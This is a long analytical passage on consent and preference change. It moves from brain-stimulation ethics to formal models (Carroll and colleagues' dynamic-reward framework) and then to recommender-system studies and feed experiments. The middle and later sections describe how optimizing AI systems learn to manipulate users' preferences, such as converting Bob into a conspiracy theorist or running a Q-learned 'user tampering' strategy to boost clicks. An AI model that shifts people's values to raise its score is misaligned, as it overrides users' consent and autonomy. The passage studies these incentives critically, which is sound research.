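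Patients do not always approve of the change, though. *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer 2011) reports that some patients feel like themselves under stimulation and look back on their years with untreated Parkinson's as a time of alienation, while others say they no longer feel like themselves. Richter quotes two patients who said they felt like "a robot" and "an electric doll". Such complaints are better evidence than praise, because these patients reject the change even though it could have led them to approve of it. By the same reasoning, if Ruth complained about her AI assistant after six months, we should take that more seriously than her delight.

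### Asking the same person twice

Praise would count for more if a patient still gave it with the influence removed. Meier and D'Sa propose checking for this even in patients who are competent both with their stimulator on and with it off. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer whose stimulator helps her to move but lowers her mood. She understands everything whether it is on or off, but her preference changes. With it on, she prefers a simple operation that will make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

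If the two answers match, the doctors can go ahead. If they differ, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed:

- follow the answer she gives in her usual state
- follow her latest answer
- follow her earliest answer
- record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other
- change the treatments on offer until she picks the same one both times

The law currently follows her latest competent decision, which may depend on how her device happened to be set that afternoon. She would probably learn the most from reading her recorded reasons, but she will always be either stimulated or unstimulated when she reads them, so she cannot judge them from a neutral state. She also may not be able to tell which of her reasons come from the stimulation. Meier and D'Sa do not choose between the five options because they think the choice depends on disputed theories of the self.

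Following the usual state seems the most dangerous of these rules outside medicine, because it favours whatever influence lasts longest. Ruth's usual state now includes her assistant. She could give it up for a month and then reconsider, but a month may not revive friendships she has neglected for half a year. The effects of the implant's current, by contrast, mostly wear off within hours. The designer of a system that serves her preferences would also have to decide whether to count her earlier or later ones.

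### How the change came about

If neither the patient's earlier verdict nor the later one can settle the matter, we might look at the process that changed the patient. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it happened, whatever the new values are. The term comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate even if it governs badly. For Ammann, legitimacy depends mainly on how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

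Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies a steady stream of videos about it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, though they end up with the same taste. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but Finley never set out to change, and the platform may have made it harder to stop and reflect.

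Roskies would judge interventions by their effects on abilities such as acting for reasons, assessing one's intentions and holding back an impulse. A cruder test would condemn any change made by acting directly on the brain, which would rule out antidepressants. Roskies gives a good reason to reject that test. She imagines that Harry has a damaged connection in his brain, so his decisions never reach his muscles. A helpful neuroscientist detects each decision and relays it across the gap, which gives Harry back his agency. Her approach fits reasonably well with Ammann's, because a person who loses the abilities Roskies lists also loses the power to correct course.

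The Dutch patient is a difficult case for Ammann's account. He chose the stimulation himself, but once it was on he could no longer competently stop it. It would be strange to call his choice illegitimate, since he understood and accepted this. The same objection arises whenever someone deliberately gives up the power to turn back, such as by walking onto a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann grants that the test will forbid some good changes, but thinks it riskier to rely on what a wiser version of the person would accept, since we don't know what that version wants and there may be more than one.

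A second example makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a peaceful man earns a million dollars for each pill he takes, but each pill makes him very slightly more murderous, and therefore slightly more willing to take the next one. He takes each pill freely and can stop after any of them, but he may end up a killer. Before the first pill, he could protect himself by signing an agreement that limits what he may do later. But his later self will disagree with the limits and be unable to escape them. So the test seems to permit him to become a killer and to count against the agreement that would prevent it.

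### Binding a future self

Agreements like this are called Ulysses contracts, after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The nearest medical equivalent is a kind of psychiatric advance directive. A woman with bipolar disorder might write down, while she is well, which drugs she will accept and who should speak for her in a crisis. Her directive becomes a Ulysses contract if she also instructs her doctors to treat her even when she objects. She may have good reason to do this, since she knows from experience that when she is manic she refuses treatment and spends her savings.

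*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* calls such an arrangement self-paternalism and objects that it is still paternalism. Staff may have to detain, restrain or forcibly medicate a patient who has changed her mind and is probably competent to do so. The objection is strong if she is competent, since English law would then follow her later refusal, but much weaker if the illness she wrote the contract to guard against has taken away her capacity.

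Even then, her contract has to fit what actually happens, and it has to say who will decide when it takes effect. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) discusses a Dutch case in which the wording was a problem. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a woman with severe dementia, following her written directive. A court acquitted the doctor, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. But the latest version of the directive asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right", and severe dementia may leave a person unable to judge that. The woman had added these words when the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm their wish just before the drugs were given.

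The Dutch Parkinson's patient was luckier than someone with dementia, because his doctors could restore his capacity. If he had demanded, while manic, that they switch off the current, they would not have needed to decide whether his demand had any authority, because complying would have made him competent and they could then have asked him what he wanted. If he had instead demanded to leave the ward with the current still on, they would have had good reason to refuse, because he would have stayed manic without the supervision he had accepted along with the mania.

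Glannon thinks the doctors had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and discuss the choice again. This would give the patient back some of the control that Ammann's test requires, but that control would depend on the doctors. As Leentjens and colleagues note, a patient can stop taking a pill by himself but largely relies on his doctor for the settings of a stimulator. Glannon adds that the doctors would also have to respect a competent refusal of any such review. This seems too strong if the refusal is lifelong, because the man could come to regret his choice without ever being competent to say so, and a yearly review would require only perhaps a day in bed with the stimulator off.

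Ruth's case is harder because she never loses capacity. Suppose that, after a year, she tells her assistant to forget her rule against bringing up her friends. Medical practice would be to follow her latest decision. But if the assistant has spent the year trying to change her mind, following that decision would reward it for doing so. A fairer rule might let her withdraw any permission at once, but make her spend a week without the assistant before she can lift a restriction. This would annoy her if she had changed her mind on her own, and a week might be too short to undo a year of influence.

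## A mathematical model of a user whose preferences can be changed

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when those preferences change. Alice's second request resembles Ruth's request that her assistant drop the rule against mentioning her friends. But Alice's assistant had learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothed her, and she is now really satisfied.

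Carroll and colleagues turn this problem into mathematics, which makes it possible to work out exactly what a system would do under each answer.

### The parts of the model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Researchers usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a transition function, and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action, and the reward function scores every step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. For a chess program, the reward function might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and no move can change that function.

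A person's scores can change, so Carroll and colleagues add a second kind of state. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* has five parts:

- *S*, the set of states of the outside world
- *Θ*, the set of cognitive states the person can be in, where a cognitive state *θ* includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the set of actions the system can take
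- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s′* and the person to *θ′* if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and *θ*
- *R*(*θ*; *s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that the person in cognitive state *θ* gives to a step from *s* to *s′* by way of action *a*

The system can influence the person through *T*, because its action can affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the world. Each cognitive state also has a score for every possible step, including steps the person would go through in a different cognitive state. Similarly, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

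The scores are what the best available technique for learning preferences would produce if a developer applied it to the user now, so they include her biases and passing moods as well as her considered values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a way to recover a single underlying "true" reward function, if one exists.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob's AI system has two actions. It can show him conspiracy videos, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. The two Bobs score a single step as follows:

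| | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him these videos, even if he came to enjoy them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he returned to his old self. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

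Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Original Bob scores the first video at −100. From then on he is a conspiracy theorist and scores each video at +100, so the running total goes −100, 0, +100. If the system does nothing, the total goes +10, +20, +30. Influencing Bob therefore gives a lower total over one or two steps but a higher total over three, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob, although Bob as he is at the start is strongly against it.

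### Whose consent counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Their paper is not about consent, but four of the objectives can be read as rules about whose consent counts. This reading, which is not theirs, treats a self as consenting to a plan if that self scores the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. That test is lenient, because people often like plans they have not agreed to.

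The other main example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He pursues this ambition only if his AI assistant motivates him, and once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it. The table gives the best policy for each man under the four rules, assuming Bob starts in his original state and the system plans at least three steps ahead.

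| Whose view counts | Name of the objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self at the start | Initial reward | Leave him alone | Always encourage him |
| The self at each moment | Real-time reward | Always show him videos | Leave him alone |
| The self at the end | Final reward | Always show him videos | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Every self he could become | Unambiguous desirability | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

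A system that counts only Bob's initial preferences relies on his prior consent. This protects Bob if the system learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one by then, the system will keep him one. If he drifts back to his old self by chance, it will convert him again, because his current objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since Bob, once influenced, will ask to stay as he is.

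Derek fares badly even though the system starts from what he had always wanted. It makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, although each step scores −10 by his current preferences. You can easily construct similar cases in which the later self is as miserable as you like. A doctor with Derek's consent would have to stop if he withdrew it. Part of the problem is that the rule lets his first self give irrevocable consent on behalf of all his later selves.

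*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a different drawback to relying on past preferences. In its model of a population of users, stronger anchoring to their historical preferences consistently made them worse off. Quickly updating the AI's estimate of users' preferences could offset some of this harm, but it would also record Bob's conversion as a new preference almost at once, and the AI would then start serving it.

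Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment avoids lock-in, and it leads the system to leave Derek alone. But this method adds up scores from different selves, so a later self's enjoyment can justify overriding an earlier self's refusal, which consent constraints do not allow.

Maximizing the sum can even mean acting against the preferences of every self. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 once influenced, so both selves would rather the system left her alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self scores both options higher.

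A defender of this rule could say that, if the scores are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, but only by assuming that scores from different selves are on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The defender might instead say that original Bob should have scored the first video far lower, to reflect everything he stood to lose, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and there is no obvious point at which these adjustments would stop.

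The result in Bob's case also holds more generally. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about people whom a system can change once and irreversibly. Suppose the system can achieve a higher average score per step after the change, by some fixed margin, than the best average it can achieve without the change. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person, because the system loses score only once by changing her but gains at every later step.

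The rule that counts the self at the end relies on later approval, which has some appeal because people often understand an experience better once they have had it. But for Bob this rule is worse than the sum, because showing him a single video is enough to produce the approval that justifies it. After the video he scores it at +100, whereas if the system had done nothing he would score that at only +10. For Derek, the best plan under this rule is to keep him at his poetry until the last step and then stop, presumably because he then recovers his old ambition and looks back with approval on a life he disliked while living it.

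### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Let *V*(*θ*, *π*) be the expected total score that the person in cognitive state *θ* gives to policy *π*, and let *π₀* be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if *V*(*θ*, *π*) ≥ *V*(*θ*, *π₀*) for every cognitive state *θ* that some policy could bring about. If several policies pass, the system chooses one that no other passing policy can beat in one of these states without scoring lower in another. None of the other seven objectives guarantees that the person in every such state will consider the system at least as good as no system.

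A similar idea had come up in a debate about nudges. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing her judgement, and suggested that she should approve both before and after. Unambiguous desirability applies a version of Pettigrew's test to a series of actions and also counts the judgements of selves the person may never become.

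The rule works well when all the selves dislike the status quo. One of the paper's characters is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The system can encourage either career, and the person will come to prefer the one they end up with. But the stuck self, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may push in either direction. It can choose the person's career arbitrarily, and under this rule all three selves would still have consented.

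Bob's original and influenced selves disagree about inaction. Over three steps, original Bob scores inaction at +30, and each video would lower his total by 110, so he vetoes any policy that includes a video. Influenced Bob scores three videos at +300 and inaction at −300, but he cannot veto inaction because it is the baseline for judging every other policy. The system therefore does nothing. It does nothing for Derek either, because the unhappy poet vetoes helping him with his greatest ambition, even though the poet won't exist unless the system creates him.

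A more powerful system can bring about more selves, and each of them could veto an action. Nobody would want to consult some of these selves. Suppose Bob's system could also send him a good newspaper every morning. Original Bob would like that, but influenced Bob might regard it as propaganda and think it worse than nothing. His veto alone would stop it, so a rule meant to protect Bob from manipulation would give a veto to the self that manipulation would produce. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious to be practical. They add that if no action passes, developers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

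Pettigrew offers a softer approach, arguing that a rational person should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. On Bob's numbers, a video leaves original Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would and influenced Bob 200 points better off, so the system would choose inaction only if original Bob had more than about 65% of the weight. Someone has to choose the weights, and the two Bobs would choose differently. If the system reconsiders the weights at every decision, it may also keep abandoning its own plans. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises a similar problem about AI companions, which could either indulge a user now or challenge her for her long-term benefit.

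### What doing nothing means

The unanimous rule and the paper's definition of influence both depend on knowing what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is called the inaction baseline. If the system always did nothing, a person might pass through various sequences of cognitive states, each with some probability. A policy influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

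This definition does not require intention. If a system earned points only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happened to change its users, it would have an influence incentive. So the definition covers the babysitter who leaves out crayons without caring whether the child draws. The definition also does not distinguish good influence from bad, so it covers teaching someone algebra.

Many systems have no obvious way to do nothing. A social media feed, for example, has to show posts in some order. Researchers have compared feeds with several baselines (newest-first order, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all), and these may give different estimates of how much a feed changed its users. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as inaction, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. They think developers should be more cautious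 about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a practical substitute. It compares people who interact with an AI model to people who get a static flip card, and measures how often each group's beliefs grow stronger or reverse. This is a sensible way to find out what the AI adds, but the card can change minds too, so the comparison does not show what people would have believed if they had been told nothing.

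Inaction can also be bad for the person. Bob might discover conspiracy theories without any help, and a system that was not allowed to change how he develops could not talk him out of them. Carroll and colleagues test an objective that forbids any departure from the baseline, and in most of their examples it permits only inaction. A tutoring program or a therapy chatbot could hardly work under such a rule, since people use them to change. They also test scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This objective lets the system push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept wanting to be a poet without its encouragement.

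For Ruth, the baseline also goes out of date. On the day she installs her assistant, she will write to her friends herself if it does nothing. A year later, when she has lost the habit, her friends may get no reply if it does nothing.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, judges the transcript instead of comparing it with a baseline. It counts a shift in a user's values as a distortion if the chatbot caused it and either the user does not endorse it or it conflicts with her authentic values. A contented Bob would endorse his shift, but it would still count as a distortion because it conflicts with his authentic values, provided someone could tell from the transcript what those were.

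### How far ahead the system plans

Influencing Bob brings a benefit only from the third step, so one possible remedy is to make the system plan less far ahead. Some researchers had recommended very short horizons, while others had described systems that influence people even when they plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that a shorter horizon can have several effects.

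A short planning horizon prevents a system from learning slow ways to influence users. A system that plans five steps ahead, for example, cannot learn in training to carry out a ten-step scheme. A short horizon can also leave too little time for the gains from influencing a user to outweigh the initial losses. But it also makes the system ignore later harm. A clickbait headline earns a higher score now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers her later scores. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose the clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead can take the later losses into account and avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, planning further ahead might also let a system discover how to make its users addicted, which takes longer than getting a click.

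Asking the user's permission for each step would not solve the clickbait problem, since she chooses every headline herself.

The worst horizon may also be an intermediate one. In one worked example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on down past zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Developers who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence her, and might wrongly assume that there was none in between.

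It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site seems to make one choice at a time, always recommending the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If the company keeps retraining the predictions on what users go on to watch, then under idealised conditions the system will end up choosing as though it had planned the whole session.

### What the numbers leave out

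Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired and would object.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same scores as Bob. Someone who is certain that the system should leave Bob alone may well be less certain about Diana, and may think the trainer should nudge her. But any rule that depends only on the scores and the transition probabilities, as all eight objectives do, must treat them alike. A designer who wants to treat Bob and Diana differently therefore needs information that the model does not contain.

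Some of that information may be about how the change happens, which Ammann's test of legitimacy examines. What Diana and Bob each think about being changed also matters. Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted it to nudge her when she didn't feel like exercising. The model cannot represent this directly, because its reward functions score events and not the replacement of one reward function by another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for such replacements. This would help with Diana, but Bob, once influenced, would presumably score his own conversion highly.

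The model also assumes that the designer already knows everyone's scores and how they change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people's judgements about who should receive a kidney, which can shift over time. Some shifts may come from careful thought, and others may mean only that a person has not yet settled on a view. The designer would have to decide which shifts to follow before writing down any scores.

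Other critics object to relying on preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences adequately represent human values.

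Perhaps the model's most important omission for a consent constraint is that Bob's system has no way to ask him anything. His objection to the first video is only a score of −100, which other scores in the sum can outweigh. A designer could add an action that asks for permission and make a refusal binding, however many satisfied conspiracy theorists the sum includes. But, as with Ruth's assistant, she would also have to restrict what the system may show him before it asks.

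## Recommender systems that can shift what users want

Bob's system had no way to ask him anything, and the software behind a real social media feed seldom asks its users what they want. It mostly infers this from what they do. This software, called a recommender system, selects and ranks posts or videos, usually by predicting how each user will respond to them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, such as whether the user would repost it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe such systems as relying on *revealed preferences*. The system treats a click on a post, for example, as a sign that the user wanted to see it.

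A system that optimises only for the next click gains nothing by changing what its users will want later. But YouTube, Meta and other companies have also worked on using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. A recommendation can then raise the system's score by changing how the user responds to later ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The platform may have more content for them, or people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A system trained for long-term engagement therefore has an influence incentive, because it can score higher by giving its users tastes that keep them clicking.

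### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain how a system could learn to shift what users want without knowing what they think. Two students might both click on the same three articles about student politics, one because he cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but only the first is likely to click on an article about federal politics. What users read also affects their interests, but the system records only their clicks. If some sequence of recommendations changes a user's interests in a way that leads to more clicks, the system can find that sequence by trial and error.

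Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They define a system as exploiting it if, in at least one situation, the system recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article each time, and its reward depended on clicks. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They also built in a backlash, so that whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, to a maximum of 75%.

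The system used a standard method called Q-learning and learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session offering mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, though the user rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it recommended left-wing articles, which the user now liked much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave the centrist user articles that user already liked.

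A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. Suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. The system can expect 1 click from those ten articles and 15 from the 20 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of 16. If all 30 articles were left-wing, it could expect only 12. With these numbers, starting with the right-wing articles produces more expected clicks if the session lasts at least 19 recommendations.

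However, a much cruder recommender earned similar totals by picking articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept converging on the manipulative strategy even though a fairly harmless one was about as good. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that gave up the manipulative strategy might lose very little.

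Carroll and colleagues studied how well a recommender serves people by the preferences they had before it changed them. Their simulated users started with similar preferences, which drifted towards whatever the users expected the system to offer, as in an economic theory that people adopt convenient preferences. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. They compared a system that looked only one step ahead, a system trained for long-term engagement, and a long-term system penalised for shifting preferences. The table gives the average engagement for each over 1,000 simulated runs. The researchers scored the items users chose by their preferences at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

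| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system shifted users' preferences into one small region of the possible preferences. It scored highest when judged by the preferences users had at the time, so they would have rated it very highly in a satisfaction survey at the end. But judged by their initial preferences, the items they chose had slightly negative value. The one-step system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so making a recommender short-sighted would not have fully protected them.

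The penalised system was optimised for a high total across all three columns. Its engagement was about 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-term system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would probably consider it significant. Random recommendations serve as the inaction baseline here, so the penalty could count against a system that helped someone discover a new interest.

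A company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from past recommendations and choices. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly but overrated the manipulative one. It estimated that system's score under users' initial preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08.

Both simulations show that ordinary training can produce a system that changes users without anyone asking for it. But they cannot show that real people change in these ways, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the backlash in their simulation on a field experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. However, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues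 (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that another field experiment found the opposite. If reading opposing views makes people less polarised, the strategy that the simulated system learned would backfire.

### Real users

The best-known field experiments changed people's feeds and found no effect on their politics. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta took consenting Facebook and Instagram users off the usual algorithms and showed them the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking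 Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related experiments on Meta's platforms that reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising. These did not change polarisation either.

Four later experiments had more mixed results. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and drew on its real recommendations. In their three main studies, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four options. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others the options were split evenly between the two sides.

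Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in real X feeds. Stray and colleagues extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X and tested five new rankings, most of them meant to reduce hostility between the parties. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) relied on X's own settings. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it.

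| Experiment | Participants and length | Main effect | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, about 23 minutes | No consistent change in policy views; two shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Straight after viewing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, seven days of altered feeds | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with less hostile content, 2.5 degrees colder with more | The day after the experiment |
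| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users, up to six months | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller | While feeds were still altered |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching the algorithm on; no significant change after switching it off | At the end of the seven weeks |

A degree is one point on a 100-point scale of warmth. In the United States, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so 1.5 degrees equals roughly two and a half years of that growth. On individual questions about policy views, X users who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, and 4.7 points more likely to give priority to issues that matter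 to Republicans, such as immigration and crime.

Gauthier and colleagues can explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. Those experiments switched an algorithm off for people who had already been using it. On X, too, switching the algorithm off did not change people's views, but switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed did. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some of these users began to follow those activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. So if they had turned the algorithm off again, much of what it had introduced would probably have stayed in their feeds.

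This is the best evidence that a feed can keep influencing people after it is switched off, but it is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, rather than switching the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. They adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but people who seek out a chronological feed may still react differently to an algorithmic one. The effect of switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 participants, since most were already using it.

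None of the other three experiments tested whether changes in attitude lasted for weeks after people's feeds went back to normal. Stray and colleagues call their effects sustainable, meaning that a platform could run the new rankings indefinitely. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw less hostile content were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the final survey found no significant difference in their emotions over the week.

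The results also conflict because the researchers changed different things. Liu and colleagues changed the political slant of one option in four, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all hostile posts from view. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that adjusting the ideological mix often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This fits most of the results, including those from Meta's platforms, where the chronological feed showed users more political content but less incivility.

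The researchers also measured different outcomes. X's algorithm made people's policy views more conservative without affecting how they felt about the parties, so researchers who measured only those feelings would have missed its political effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party feelings may be too rigid to shift in a few weeks, though a week of less hostile posts shifted them slightly in Piccardi's experiment.

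Liu and colleagues tested the shortest exposure, 23 minutes. Their slanted recommendations led people to choose more videos from one side, and they acknowledge that months of exposure might have effects that 23 minutes did not. Even so, their results count against the popular claim that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. In a fourth study, increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage had no more effect on people's views than videos of constant extremity.

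Real feeds can change what people think, but the measured changes are much smaller than those in the simulations. They also don't show that any company's system learned to get more clicks by changing its users. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists simply because people engaged with their posts.

### Terms of use

In 2014, Facebook employees and academic collaborators published an experiment in which they removed positive posts from one group of users' feeds and negative posts from another's. The emotional language in the users' own posts shifted accordingly. Nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part, and the defence was that they had accepted Facebook's terms of use. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* suggests that the criticism that followed may be why no major platform has since admitted to anything similar.

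The defence fails even on DeGrazia and Millum's view, which requires only that a person know that she is consenting and what she is consenting to. Someone who accepts general terms to see her cousin's photographs does not learn that the company may test whether it can make her sadder.

Facebook could have made the better argument that a ranking change should not need consent just because scientists study the result. Its feed already promoted some posts over others for commercial reasons, and the company did not seek fresh consent each time it changed the ranking. One reply is that these researchers set out to see whether they could alter people's emotions, but a feed that unintentionally makes people angry can affect them just as much. If the experiment needed consent, that seems to be a reason to ask for more consent to ordinary ranking.

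The later experiments did obtain informed consent, though the researchers could not tell participants exactly what would change without risking the results. In Piccardi's experiment, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Some participants were in control groups, whose feeds were unchanged. Agreeing to an unspecified change seems reasonable for ten days in return for $20, but it would be much less reasonable as a permanent condition of using a platform.

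### Clicks, continued use and the choice of a feed

A platform might reply that its users consent by clicking on what it shows them. Milli and colleagues tested how well clicks match what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The recent tweets served as a comparison, because a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect a user's decision to follow angry people.

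Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said that its selection made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this feed. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's existing views.

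Economists often trust behaviour over statements, because people may tell an interviewer what sounds good and then do something else. Twitter's users may have wanted the angry tweets and been embarrassed to say so, but that would not make their clicks consent. If Ruth clicks on a furious post about a politician, she shows at most that she wanted to read it. She has not agreed that the company may keep showing her such posts until she is furious too. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the clicks are themselves a product of the tampering by the second half of a session. Asking users what they want has the same weakness if the company asks only after the feed has changed them.

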